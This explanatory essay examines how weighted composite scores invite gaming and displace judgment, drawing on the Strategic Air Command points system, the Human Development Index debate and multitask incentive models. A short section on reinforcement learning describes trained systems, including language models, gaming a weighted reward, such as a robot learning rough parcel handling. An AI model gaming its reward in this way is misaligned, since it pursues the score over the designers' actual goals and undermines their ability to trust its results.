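# Why combining several objectives into one weighted score invites gaming and displaces personal judgment

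## The argument and where it comes from

A composite score is a single number that combines several separate measurements. It is usually calculated by multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding the results, so measurements with larger weights affect the total more. Magazines use composite scores to rank universities, health services to rate hospitals, and employers to calculate bonuses. Engineers who train AI systems do something very similar when they add several rewards into one number for training to increase.

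Critics say that composite scores invite gaming, in which people raise the score in ways that do not serve, or even harm, the goals behind it. They also say that people who work under somebody else's weights stop judging for themselves what matters. Defenders reply that competing goals have to be weighed somehow, and that a formula fixed in advance at least treats everyone alike.

### A score for bomber units

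In 1949 the Strategic Air Command, the part of the United States Air Force that kept nuclear bombers ready to fly, introduced a points scheme called the Management Control System. Zinnecker (1964), in *An Investigation of the Management Control System of the Strategic Air Command*, described the scheme using its manuals and interviews with people who worked under it. About forty items earned points. Flying operations accounted for roughly 45 per cent of the total, equipment and maintenance for 35, personnel for 10, and other items for the rest. One item, Sorties Delivered, was worth up to 300 points to a bomber unit and measured how many scheduled training flights the maintenance crews had ready on the day. A unit that cancelled 6 of 352 flights delivered 98.3 per cent of them and earned the same percentage of the points, about 295.

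A committee of four field commanders reviewed the items and their point values every year, and the Commander in Chief made the final decision. Squadron commanders and mechanics had no vote on the weights. One general wrote that top commanders could "play" the system "like a piano", adding items and shifting weights as their priorities changed. Headquarters turned each field unit's points into one percentage and displayed the units' standings side by side. Many commanders used smaller versions of the scheme to score their own squadrons.

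One officer told Zinnecker about a B-47 bomber whose navigator found before take-off that his radar was dead. The repair would take several hours, and the unit calculated that it would lose fewer points by launching on schedule. The crew therefore flew, unable to do any of the training the flight was meant for. The officer claimed that such cases were not rare.

Most of the people Zinnecker interviewed nevertheless thought the system did more good than harm. Everyone he asked in the Strategic Air Command thought it made their operation more effective, although eight of fourteen thought it also made the operation less efficient. The Tactical Air Command, which flew fighters, had copied the scheme more recently, so its people could compare before and after. Sixteen of seventeen said their unit had become more effective, and fourteen of those sixteen said it had also become more efficient. These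 are opinions that serving officers gave to a fellow officer, and they do not measure readiness for war. But von Bargen, a veteran, remembers the programme as disastrous and traces it to Robert McNamara's faith in numbers, though it began twelve years before McNamara took over the Defense Department in 1961.

### Ridgway's comparison

In 1956, the management scholar V. F. Ridgway set out the problem in general terms in *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, which appeared in the second issue of *Administrative Science Quarterly*. The article compared three ways of measuring work: by one measure, by several separate measures, and by a composite measure.

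In a summary of the article, the accounting professor Martin describes two of its cases against using a single measure. A public employment office rated its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, and they held quick interviews and placed very few applicants in jobs. Investigators in a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, and towards the end of the month they picked easy cases while harder, urgent ones waited.

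The obvious fix is to measure more things. Peter Drucker, the best-known management writer of the period, had recommended measuring eight in 1954, among them innovation, profitability, worker attitude and public responsibility. But suppose a factory manager answers for both output and accidents, and can raise output by running the line faster. The manager cannot tell from two separate figures whether the extra output is worth the extra accidents. Ridgway saw this difficulty and wrote that without a composite the individual is "forced to rely upon his judgment" about whether a gain on one criterion outweighs a loss on another (quoted in Carattino, *Quantifying performance using multiple measurements*).

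With a composite, whoever sets the weights decides in advance how much each objective counts. Martin reports that Ridgway saw an advantage in this. When measures are separate, a manager under pressure on one can neglect another. Under a composite, that neglect lowers the same number the manager is trying to raise, so there is less reason to try it. Zinnecker found a similar effect in an operations officer who was responsible only for preparing air crews but spent almost a quarter of his working time with the maintenance section that repaired their electronics. The officer believed that this raised the maintenance score and also let his crews finish their training sooner. A wing commander praised the points system for getting his squadron commanders, who each cared mainly about their own squadron, to consider the whole wing.

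Ridgway had two examples of composites in use. The American Institute of Management used one to rank the managements of corporations, and he mentioned no trouble with it, though the institute stood outside the companies it ranked. The other was an Air Force measure, with which he reported tension, conflicts of role and value, low morale, antagonism between crews, and distorted communication. This measure may have been the Management Control System, since the service and the dates fit, but that is a guess. The problems were mostly about how people got along, and apart from the distorted communication, little of what he reported was gaming. Zinnecker's interviews provide more evidence that composites in particular invite gaming than Ridgway's Air Force case does.

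Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon (later a Nobel laureate) saw the difficulty of weighting as early as 1938, in a book on how to evaluate city services. *Holding accountability to account* recounts their conclusion that numerical measures were mostly unsuitable, partly because a police force or a library has several purposes and an evaluator would need difficult judgments to weight them. Somebody still has to make those judgments to produce a composite score, and usually does so at a distance from the work.

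Ridgway considered the need for personal judgment a drawback of separate measures, whereas many later critics consider the loss of that judgment a harm of composites. Ridgway came close to their concern when he wrote that people probably read even purely informational measures "as definitions of the important aspects of that job". Austin (1996) quotes this remark in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* to show how hard it is to measure people without also steering them.

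### Four claims

The case against composite scores comes down to four claims:

1. Combining several measurements into one number discards information.
2. The weights fix trade-off rates, that is, how much of one dimension makes up for the loss of one unit of another.
3. Effort goes where the score rises most cheaply.
4. People stop weighing the goals for themselves.

The arithmetic behind the claims about information and trade-off rates is short. Write the score as

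$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n,$$

where each $x$ is a measurement and each $w$ its weight. Many different sets of measurements give the same $S$. A unit that bombs accurately and trains its recruits badly can tie with one that does the reverse, and nobody can tell them apart from the total. (The Air Force limited the damage by keeping the separate figures and requiring a written explanation for many of the items that fell below standard, so what went missing was missing only from the ranking.) As for trade-off rates, a loss of one unit on dimension 1 needs a gain of $w_1/w_2$ units on dimension 2 to make up for it.

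Two of the Air Force items illustrate such a rate. Each percentage point of Sorties Delivered was worth 3 points. A training item gave 5 points for each percentage point of airmen who passed their qualifying tests, up to a pass rate of 86 per cent, above which further passes earned nothing. In a period that counted both items, a unit with a pass rate of 80 per cent could make up for a drop of 5 percentage points in Sorties Delivered by raising its pass rate to 83 per cent. Perhaps no member of the committee believed that those two changes were worth the same, but the score counted them equally.

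The claim about effort depends on people noticing the easy points and pursuing them, as well as on arithmetic. One squadron commander was scored on an item that rewarded suggestions for improving procedures. He ordered every man to hand in one suggestion, whatever its merit, then held them in reserve and released a few each month at the rate that earned full points. He was convinced that the other squadron commanders did much the same. But designers can look for easy points too. Mechanics sometimes took a part from one aircraft to get another off the ground on time, so the Tactical Air Command set its points so that a unit lost more by taking the part than it could gain from the punctual take-off. Zinnecker judged that this discouraged the practice. The claim about effort therefore depends partly on how well the designers foresaw what people would do.

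The claim that people stop weighing the goals for themselves is different because it concerns what they think as well as what they do. A person might at first treat the weights as the terms of a job, then come to see them as an account of what is important. This is roughly what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

Lost information, fixed trade-off rates and easy points together explain gaming. The claim that a score displaces people's own judgment is separate, and either claim could hold without the other. The officer who described the B-47 flight knew it was a waste. His unit gamed the score, but he kept his own view of what the flight was for. Another commander might never chase easy points, yet believe that bar profits at the officers' club matter one-twentieth as much as efficient air refuelling because the Tactical Air Command's manual gave them one-twentieth of the points.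 An auditor would find nothing wrong with his conduct, but he would have stopped judging for himself what his unit should care about. Audits and better-chosen weights may reduce gaming without restoring that commander's judgment. They could even make his case worse, because a formula that rarely produces absurd results gives him little reason to question it.

### Goodhart's law

The gaming half of the argument resembles a well-known observation that the British economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. Most people know the idea in a shorter form, which Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”* gives as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics in 1979.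 In a passage that Austin quotes, he argued that the more officials rely on an indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the process it monitors.

Goodhart's law applies to any target, and Ridgway's job interviewers went wrong without any weighted score. The law therefore cannot show by itself that composites are worse than single measures. Composites may well be better, since they cover more of the job. But unlike a single measure, a composite lets people offset a failure on one measured dimension with points from another.

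The short form of the law also overstates the problem, because a measure that becomes a target may lose only some of its value. The Strategic Air Command offered two kinds of evidence that its scores were still informative. Headquarters compared results at McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas from shortly after the command took over the base with results from four years later. The share of available points that the base earned had risen from 78 to 100 per cent for on-the-job training and from 50 to 80 per cent for ground safety, but either real improvement or gaming could have produced these gains. The unannounced readiness inspections are more persuasive, because inspectors made a unit prepare its aircraft and crews as if for war and gained nothing from its score. According to the command's comptroller, General Albert Pearl, the inspections showed year after year that the system was a "fairly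 good indicator" of which units would have trouble. Pearl was not a neutral witness, since his own office compiled the scores, but the inspections he cited were a check from outside the system. The command also added items and adjusted weights when inspections found problems that the points had missed.

### Reward as a score

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, and a program scores what it did with a number called the reward. The training procedure then makes actions that brought more reward more likely. The system's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and the goal of training is a policy that collects as much reward as possible on average.

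Designers usually care about more than one thing. They might want a warehouse robot to move parcels quickly and also to leave them undamaged. A common solution is to define a reward for each and add them up with weights:

$$r = w_1 r_{\text{speed}} + w_2 r_{\text{undamaged}}.$$

This is a composite score, like the Air Force's percentage. The designers set the weights, and the score is used to evaluate the policy. If the weights penalize a broken parcel less than they reward the seconds saved by rough handling, training will tend towards rough handling, whether or not the designers considered that trade-off. In the unit with the dead radar, at least one officer could see that the flight was pointless and say so afterwards, but a training procedure that compares policies only by their reward includes no such independent judgment.

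The argument about gaming therefore applies to machines with little change, including to the language models that developers now train with weighted rewards. The argument about judgment is harder to apply, because a robot that learns from scratch has no earlier view of its goals for a score to displace. The people most at risk of no longer weighing the goals may be the designers, once they have chosen the weights and begun to track a single score.

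## What a weight does and what a single score hides

Designers build a composite score $S$ by choosing the dimensions, putting the measurements on a common scale, giving each dimension a weight, and adding up the weighted results.

Suppose an education ministry wants to score universities on research, teaching and access. It might measure research in papers per academic, teaching by the percentage of students who graduate, and access by the percentage who come from poor families. Adding papers to percentages would make no sense, so the ministry first rescales each measurement. A common method gives the lowest university on each dimension 0 and the highest 100, and places the others in proportion:

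$$x = 100 \times \frac{X - X_{\min}}{X_{\max} - X_{\min}},$$

where $X$ is the original measurement and $x$ the rescaled one. The ministry then sets weights of 0.5 for research, 0.3 for teaching and 0.2 for access. Two universities might come out like this:

| University | Research | Teaching | Access | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 50 | 40 + 12 + 10 = 62 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 65 | 25 + 24 + 13 = 62 |

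The universities tie, although A is far ahead on research and B scores twice as high on teaching. Many other combinations of scores also give 62. A university can get 62 with any research score from 24 to 100, and one with scores of 100, 40 and 0 gets it despite coming last in the country on access. A student who cares mainly about teaching learns very little from the total.

With these weights, a loss of 10 points in teaching lowers the composite score by 3 points, and a gain of 6 points in research raises it by 3 again. This rate is the same whether a university's teaching is superb or dreadful. Munda and Nardo (2005) point out in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* that in a sustainability index built as a weighted sum, economic growth can make up for environmental destruction, and clean air can make up for a loss of drinking water.

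### Trade-off rates and importance

People who set weights usually intend them to reflect importance. Munda and Nardo quote OECD advice to give greater weight to components "considered to be more significant". *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) describes a procedure in which each expert divides 100 tokens among the variables, giving more to those he or she considers more important. Each variable's share of the tokens becomes its weight.

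In a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Munda and Nardo argue that it is a mistake to treat weights as measures of importance when they are used to calculate a weighted sum. A weight has no meaning until one knows the units of the thing it multiplies, whereas a person can believe that protecting species matters more than national income without mentioning any units.

In their example, the designers of an index decide that an extra 100 million euros of national income should make up for a drop of one percentage point in the share of species under protection. If the formula uses national income in euros, the weight on species has to be 100 million times the weight on income. If the designers switch to income per head in a country of one million people, 100 million euros becomes 100 euros each, so the weight on species need only be 100 times the weight on income. The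 ratio of the weights falls by a factor of a million, even though the designers still accept the same trade-off between income and species protection.

Rescaling the measurements does not remove the problem, because the result depends on which countries or universities happen to be in the comparison. Suppose the share of poor students ranges from 5 to 45 per cent across the ministry's universities. A university that raises its share by 8 percentage points gains 20 points on access, and so 4 points on its composite score. Then a new university opens with a share of 85 per cent. The range doubles, and the same increase now adds only 2 points. The reward for admitting poor students has halved without any decision by the ministry, which still gives access a weight of 0.2.

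The consistent way to set weights for a sum is to start from the trade-offs. Munda and Nardo describe a method in which people compare two cases that differ on only two variables, and adjust one variable until they no longer prefer either case. The ministry's officials might decide that 6 points of research would make up for a loss of 10 in teaching, and that 4 points of research would make up for a loss of 10 in access. The weight on teaching must then be 0.6 of the weight on research, and the weight on access 0.4 of it. If the weights must add up to 1, they are 0.5 for research, 0.3 for teaching and 0.2 for access. This is harder than handing out tokens and requires measurements without much error, which Munda and Nardo suspect is why most designers don't do it.

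Weights do express importance in some ways of combining measurements. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo describe one in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation* that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It compares two universities one dimension at a time and gives the whole weight of each dimension to whichever is better on it, however small the margin. University A would collect 0.5 for research, and B would collect 0.3 for teaching and 0.2 for access, so they would tie again. But if A's research score dropped from 80 to 51, A would still beat B's 50 and collect the full 0.5, whereas its weighted sum would fall from 62 to 47.5. The drawback is that this method ignores the size of a lead.

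### How the Human Development Index is weighted

The Human Development Index shows how hard it can be to read a trade-off from a set of weights. The United Nations Development Programme has published this index of health, education and income since 1990 as a broader measure of progress than national income. Until 2009 it was a weighted sum, with one third each for life expectancy and income, and education's third split into two ninths for adult literacy and one ninth for school enrolment. Since 2010 it has been the geometric mean of the three dimensions (the cube root of their product), so that strength in one makes up less easily for weakness in another.

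The three dimensions still have equal weights. Their trade-off rates are no longer constant, however. For any formula, the trade-off rate between two dimensions is the ratio of the speeds at which the score rises with each of them:

$$\text{trade-off rate} = \frac{\partial S/\partial x_1}{\partial S/\partial x_2}.$$

In a weighted sum this is just $w_1/w_2$. In a geometric mean it depends on where a country already stands.

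UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) contain a worked example from which one can calculate such a rate. Life expectancy is on a scale that runs from 20 years, which counts as 0, to 85 years, which counts as 1. Income per person runs from \$100 to \$75,000 a year on a logarithmic scale, so that a doubling of income counts equally wherever it starts. Benin has a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of \$3,806. Its scores are 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, and its HDI is

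$$(0.628 \times 0.396 \times 0.550)^{1/3} = 0.515.$$

If people in Benin lived one year less on average, the health score would fall by about 2.5 per cent. To keep the HDI where it was, the income score would have to rise from 0.550 to 0.564, which takes an income of about \$4,170. In the HDI, a year of life expectancy in Benin is therefore equivalent to roughly \$360 of income per person per year. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of \$50,000, the same calculation gives about \$5,550.

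Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, did these calculations when the new formula came out. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) reported that the 2010 index valued an extra year of life at about \$9,000 in the richest countries and at \$0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents a head and shortened lives by a year would have raised its HDI. Zimbabwe was an extreme case because the formula multiplies its components, and the country's income was so close to the bottom of the scale that a tiny gain in dollars was a large proportional gain. But the next lowest figure, for Liberia, was only \$5.51. The switch to multiplication had lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

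Francisco Rodríguez, who led research at the UNDP's report office, defended the new formula. He argued in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that people should judge a method by the soundness of its principles, whichever region it makes look better or worse. Ravallion (2010) reports in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that Rodríguez also thought it "incorrect" to calculate the money value of extra years of life at all. Yet Rodríguez criticized the old index for letting one dimension substitute perfectly for another, which is a complaint about trade-offs. Ravallion seems right that nobody can make this complaint and also treat the trade-offs as irrelevant.

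Sensible trade-offs are not enough to make an index sensible, though. Ravallion proposed a different formula to repair the HDI. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, an article in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, compared the two and concluded that the family of formulas he drew on had more sensible trade-offs, but that the HDI ranked countries more sensibly. A designer probably has to check both the trade-offs and the rankings.

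### Effective weights

A ranking can also depend on a dimension much more, or much less, than its weight suggests. Suppose two dimensions each have a weight of 0.5, but scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on the first and 5 on the second. A university gains 10 points in the composite score for being one standard deviation above average on the first dimension, but only 2.5 for being one standard deviation above average on the second.

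If the two dimensions are uncorrelated, the variance of the composite score is the sum of two parts:

$$0.5^2 \times 20^2 + 0.5^2 \times 5^2 = 100 + 6.25.$$

The first dimension supplies 100 of the 106.25, or 94 per cent. This share is its effective weight. Psychologists who studied test scores in the 1960s gave a general definition, which also works when dimensions are correlated:

$$\text{effective weight of dimension } i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(w_ix_i,\, S)}{\operatorname{var}(S)}.$$

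The trade-off rate in this example is still one to one, so a point gained on either dimension earns a university the same credit. The stated weights therefore correctly describe how much each gain raises a university's score, but they badly mislead a reader who wants to know why one university ranks above another.

Dividing each measurement by its standard deviation gives every dimension the same spread, but correlations between dimensions can still make some influence the total more than others. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with equal weights and equal spreads. People who do well at teaching also tend to do well at administration (a correlation of 0.7), and publications are uncorrelated with either. The squared correlation with the total score is then 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two. A researcher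 could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, despite their equal weights.

Paruolo and colleagues went on to measure this kind of influence in six published indices, counting the 2009 and 2010 editions of the HDI separately. Their measure, which they call the main effect, is

$$\eta_i^2 = \frac{\operatorname{var}\left(E[S \mid x_i]\right)}{\operatorname{var}(S)}.$$

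If universities are sorted into groups with the same teaching score, the main effect of teaching reflects how much the average composite score differs between groups. If the averages are all the same, knowing a university's teaching score doesn't change its expected composite score, and the main effect is 0. If the teaching score completely determines the composite score, the main effect is 1. The main effects of correlated dimensions can add up to more than 1, so it helps to rescale them to sum to 100 per cent, as Saltelli and colleagues did for the two university rankings. The table gives some of the results, with the shares for the other indices calculated in the same way.

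| Index | Dimension | Stated weight | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | Alumni with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals | 10% | 15% |
| Times university ranking, 2008 | Opinion of employers | 10% | 24% |
| Times university ranking, 2008 | Ratio of staff to students | 20% | 9% |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | School enrolment | 11% | 25% |
| Human Development Index, 2010 | Income | 33% | 34% |
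| Index of African Governance, 2008 | Rule of law and corruption | 20% | 26% |
| Sustainable Society Index, 2008 | Sustainable use of resources | 29% | 59% |
| Sustainable Society Index, 2008 | Sustainable world | 29% | 6% |

The ratio of staff to students was the main measure of teaching in the Times ranking, but it had less than half the influence its weight implied. Opinion surveys of academics and employers together had half the stated weight but about 60 per cent of the influence. In the Shanghai ranking, each of the six indicators had between 15 and 19 per cent of the influence, although some had twice the weight of others.

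The four indicators in the 2009 HDI had weights from 11 to 33 per cent but almost equal influence. Countries where people live long also tend to be rich, literate and well schooled, so each indicator ranks countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such a case "little more than cosmetic". The 2010 edition came closest to its stated weights. This wasn't due to its new formula, because a plain average of the same three dimensions gave the same balance.

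The Sustainable Society Index had the largest gap between its stated weights and the actual influence of its dimensions. Two dimensions shared the largest weight, two sevenths each, but one had a main effect of 0.64 and the other 0.06. Countries that did well on some dimensions often did badly on others, so the differences cancelled out in the total.

Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would have given each dimension its intended influence in five of the six indices, leaving out the 2010 HDI. For four of the five, at least one weight had to be negative, which would have lowered a country's or university's score for doing better on that dimension. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with all positive weights. It needed 0.41 on "sustainable world" and 0.16 on "sustainable use of resources", although the designers meant the two to count equally.

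A dimension's main effect includes influence that comes from its correlation with other dimensions, so even a dimension with a weight of zero would show a main effect if it were correlated with weighted ones. School enrolment in the 2009 HDI had a quarter of the influence partly because countries with high enrolment were also rich. That doesn't mean a country could climb the ranking as easily by enrolling more children as by getting richer. But the main effects do show that a reader can't assume "20 per cent for teaching" describes what decides the ranking.

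### Two hospital metrics and one score

Someone who sees a hospital's composite score rise might hope that no part of its performance has got worse. In *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*, Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024) studied when published scores can guarantee this. They allowed an agency to publish several scores, each a weighted sum of the underlying measurements, and worked out the fewest it would need to ensure that whenever no score has fallen, no measurement has got worse.

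One of their examples has two measurements, deaths from pneumonia and excessive use of antibiotics. A hospital that prescribes more freely saves some pneumonia patients but gives antibiotics to more people who don't need them. Both measurements are scored so that higher is better, and the hospital's options lie on a straight line where each unit of improvement on deaths lowers the antibiotics score by half a unit. Any move along the line therefore improves one measurement and worsens the other. A single weighted score rises in one direction along the line, unless its weights cancel the two effects exactly, in which case it stays level. Either way, one measurement can get worse without lowering the single score, so the agency has to publish both measurements.

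When two measurements always rise and fall together, one score is enough. The paper suggests that deaths from COVID-19 and from pneumonia might come close to this, and the agency could publish either.

The problem can arise even when objectives don't directly conflict. If a hospital can change its results on deaths and antibiotics independently, it can improve by 3 units on one and slip by 1 on the other, and an equally weighted score will rise. Kabra and colleagues show that, in general, measurements that can vary freely need one score each. An agency can sometimes use fewer scores if fixed relationships tie the measurements together. Suppose, for example, that the first and third of four measurements always add up to the same total as the second and fourth. Three scores are then enough, but only if some of the weights are negative, which means a hospital that improved on all four measurements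 could see one of its published scores drop. If no weight can be negative, the agency needs four scores.

These results set a strict standard, since they rule out even a trivial decline on any dimension. Many people would accept a few unnecessary prescriptions in exchange for a large fall in deaths, but they would have to look at both measurements to know that this was the tradeoff.

If all the weights are positive, a single score still offers a weaker guarantee, that the outcome with the highest possible score is Pareto-optimal. This means that no available alternative is better on one dimension without being worse on another. Kabra and colleagues use this fact, which can be proved by contradiction. If the top-scoring outcome were not Pareto-optimal, some available alternative would be at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. With positive weights, that alternative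 would have a higher score, so the first outcome could not have been the top-scoring one.

So a hospital that has maximized its score cannot improve one objective without worsening another. This guarantee doesn't cover a hospital that has only raised its score, and it doesn't determine which Pareto-optimal outcome to expect. In the antibiotics example, every point on the line is Pareto-optimal, so the guarantee rules out none of them, and the best-scoring point depends on the weights. If the weight on deaths is more than half the weight on antibiotics, the score is highest when the hospital prescribes as freely as it can. If it is less than half, the score is highest when the hospital prescribes as sparingly as it can. A small change in the weights across that threshold would move the best-scoring policy from one extreme to the other. Real hospitals probably face a curve, because the first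 extra prescriptions save more lives than the last, and then the best score can lie between the extremes.

### Trade-offs with and without a formula

Defenders of composite scores reply that people make trade-offs whether or not they write them down. A hospital board that spends money on hiring nurses instead of infection control has put one goal ahead of another. With a formula, the trade-off is at least written down, so other people can check it and object.

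The dispute over the HDI supports this reply. Because the UNDP had published its formula and data, Ravallion could work out that the index valued a year of life in Zimbabwe at 51 cents. If a committee had ranked the countries by general impression, its members might have held equally strange views about longevity, but no outsider could have worked out what those views were.

A published formula also allows outsiders to test how much a ranking depends on its weights. *Robust multidimensional welfare comparisons* (Athanassoglou, 2013) assumes that there is often no single right set of weights, and calculates what proportion of the reasonable sets would rank one option above another. In one example, the first option scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four dimensions, and the second scores 4, 3, 2 and 1.5. With equal weights, the second wins narrowly, by 2.625 to 2.5. If critics may redistribute a tenth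 of the total weight, only 9 per cent of the possible sets of weights reverse the result. If they may redistribute half, 41 per cent do. A reader could therefore trust the ranking if critics disagree slightly about the weights, but not if they disagree widely.

But publishing weights doesn't make the trade-offs visible. The HDI's three equal weights look harmless, and the 51 cents became known only after an economist did the calculus. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion expected that most users would not notice how much the new version had reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries. Paruolo and colleagues quote a similar complaint from a 2009 commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, that index makers often publish their weighting procedures but seldom explain or justify the value judgments these imply. Effective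 weights are even harder to see, because they depend on everybody's results as well as on the formula. Publishers could do much to answer this objection by printing a few trade-off rates and effective weights next to the stated weights.

The reply also doesn't show that the official applies fixed weights. An official who prefers university B to university A has decided that 40 more points in teaching and 15 more in access are worth more than 30 in research. That doesn't commit the official to giving up 10 points of teaching for 6 of research at every other university. The same official might hold that no research score makes up for a teaching score below 20, and no set of weights in a plain sum can express that rule for every possible combination of scores.

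## How effort follows the weights

Someone trying to maximize a composite score will put effort where an hour adds most to the total, which may not be the dimension with the largest weight. Suppose a university department scores its lecturers on research, with a weight of 0.6, and on teaching, with a weight of 0.4. One lecturer has ten spare hours a week. Each hour of research raises her research score by 1 point, and each hour of preparing classes raises her teaching score by 2. An hour of research therefore adds 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to her composite score, and an hour of preparation adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If she wants the highest total, she will spend all ten hours preparing classes, despite teaching's lower weight, and gain 8 points instead of the 6 she would gain from research.

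The lecturer spends her time on the activity with the highest weight multiplied by points gained per hour. A colleague who gains 2 points from an hour of research and 1 from an hour of preparation would do the opposite under the same weights. As in the antibiotics example, a small change in the weights can switch the best choice from one extreme to the other. With 0.65 on research and 0.35 on teaching, the lecturer would still spend all ten hours on teaching, but with 0.7 and 0.3 she would spend them all on research.

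These all-or-nothing results depend on every hour being as productive as the one before. If her tenth hour of preparation helps less than her first, she may do better to divide her time.

### When tasks compete for attention

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the model that later work on this problem usually starts from. An employer pays a worker a fixed sum plus a set rate for each point of measured performance on each task, so the rates work like weights. The worker adds effort to a task until the next unit would cost as much, in tiredness or lost time, as it would earn:

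$$w_i = \frac{\partial C}{\partial e_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on task $i$, $e_i$ is the effort the worker puts into it, and $C$ is the total cost of effort to the worker.

In the simplest case each task has its own separate cost, $ce_i^2/2$, and the rule gives $e_i = w_i/c$. With $c = 1$ and weights of 0.7 for research and 0.3 for teaching, the lecturer puts 0.7 units of effort into research and 0.3 into teaching. Teaching gets less effort but always gets some, and a higher weight on research takes nothing away from it. (This assumes that a unit of effort earns one point on either task. If it earns more on one of them, that task's weight has to be multiplied by the number of points.)

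But a lecturer who has spent the morning on a research paper usually finds it harder to prepare a class in the afternoon. A cost function that allows for this is

$$C = \frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2}{2} + k\,e_1e_2,$$

where $k$ is larger the more each task gets in the way of the other. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and $k = 0.5$, she puts 0.7 units of effort into research. The first bit of teaching would then cost her 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 per unit and earn her only 0.3, so she does none. In general she drops teaching once $w_2$ is at most $k w_1$. When she does some of both, her efforts are

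$$e_1 = \frac{w_1 - kw_2}{1-k^2}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{w_2 - kw_1}{1-k^2}.$$

The table shows her effort on research and teaching for three pairs of weights. In the last column, $k$ is negative, which means each task makes the other easier, as when research gives her material for her classes.

| Weights (research, teaching) | Separate tasks, k = 0 | Competing tasks, k = 0.5 | Tasks that help each other, k = −0.5 |
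|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.53, 0.13 | 1.07, 0.93 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70, 0 | 1.13, 0.87 |

When tasks compete, a modest difference in weights becomes a large difference in effort. Weights of 60 and 40 per cent produce an 80:20 split, and teaching gets no effort once its weight falls to a third. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly work with the extreme case in which only the worker's total effort matters ($k = 1$). Any task with a slightly lower weight then gets no effort. So the popular claim that people pursue the highest-weighted dimension is correct when points are equally easy to earn on every task and the tasks compete strongly.

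### Goals outside the score

When Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing, Americans were arguing over whether to pay schoolteachers according to their students' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to concentrate on the basic skills that the tests measured and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

Suppose that teachers do some of both without any bonus, and that the school then pays one for test results. With the cost function above, every extra unit of effort on basic skills takes $k$ units away from thinking skills. If a unit of effort is worth $B_1$ to the school when it goes into basic skills and $B_2$ when it goes into thinking skills, the best bonus rate, leaving measurement error aside, is

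$$w_1 = B_1 - kB_2.$$

If the two kinds of skill are equally valuable and $k$ is 0.5, the school should pay only half what basic skills are worth to it. If thinking skills are worth twice as much, it should pay no bonus, however reliable the tests are. But if learning to read well makes children easier to teach in other ways, $k$ is negative, and the bonus should be larger than the value of the basic skills alone. The two sides could agree about what matters in education and still disagree about bonuses because they expect different values of $k$.

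In another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a homeowner hires a builder and can tell whether the job is finished on time but cannot measure care, courtesy or good advice. They assume that the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed price and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care. They also assume that a job done with no care is worthless. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality would then lead the builder to put all their effort into speed, so the homeowner should offer a fixed price.

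In fact, home renovation contracts rarely include such bonuses, while commercial construction contracts, whose buyers can better specify and check quality, often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that renovation contracts may also lack them because homeowners often change their plans halfway through, which would void a deadline. They also cite fast-food chains, where franchisees of companies like McDonald's paid the company at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value loses money, whereas a manager with a bonus for current sales could neglect it at the company's expense. These patterns suggest that employers expect effort to move towards whatever they pay for, but they don't measure how far it moves.

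### Noise and distortion

A score can cover every goal and still measure them poorly. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, distinguished two properties of a performance measure. Risk comes from movements in the measure that the worker cannot control. Distortion is a mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and those that raise what the employer values.

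Noise is a reason to lower a weight. Workers who dislike uncertain pay want compensation for bearing it, so incentives based on a noisy measure cost the employer more. For tasks with separate costs, Holmstrom and Milgrom's best weight is

$$w_i = \frac{B_i}{1 + rc\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the measurement error and $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk. Take two tasks that each have a value of 1, with $r$ and $c$ also equal to 1. If the error variance is 0.25 on one task and 4 on the other, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, although the employer values the two tasks equally.

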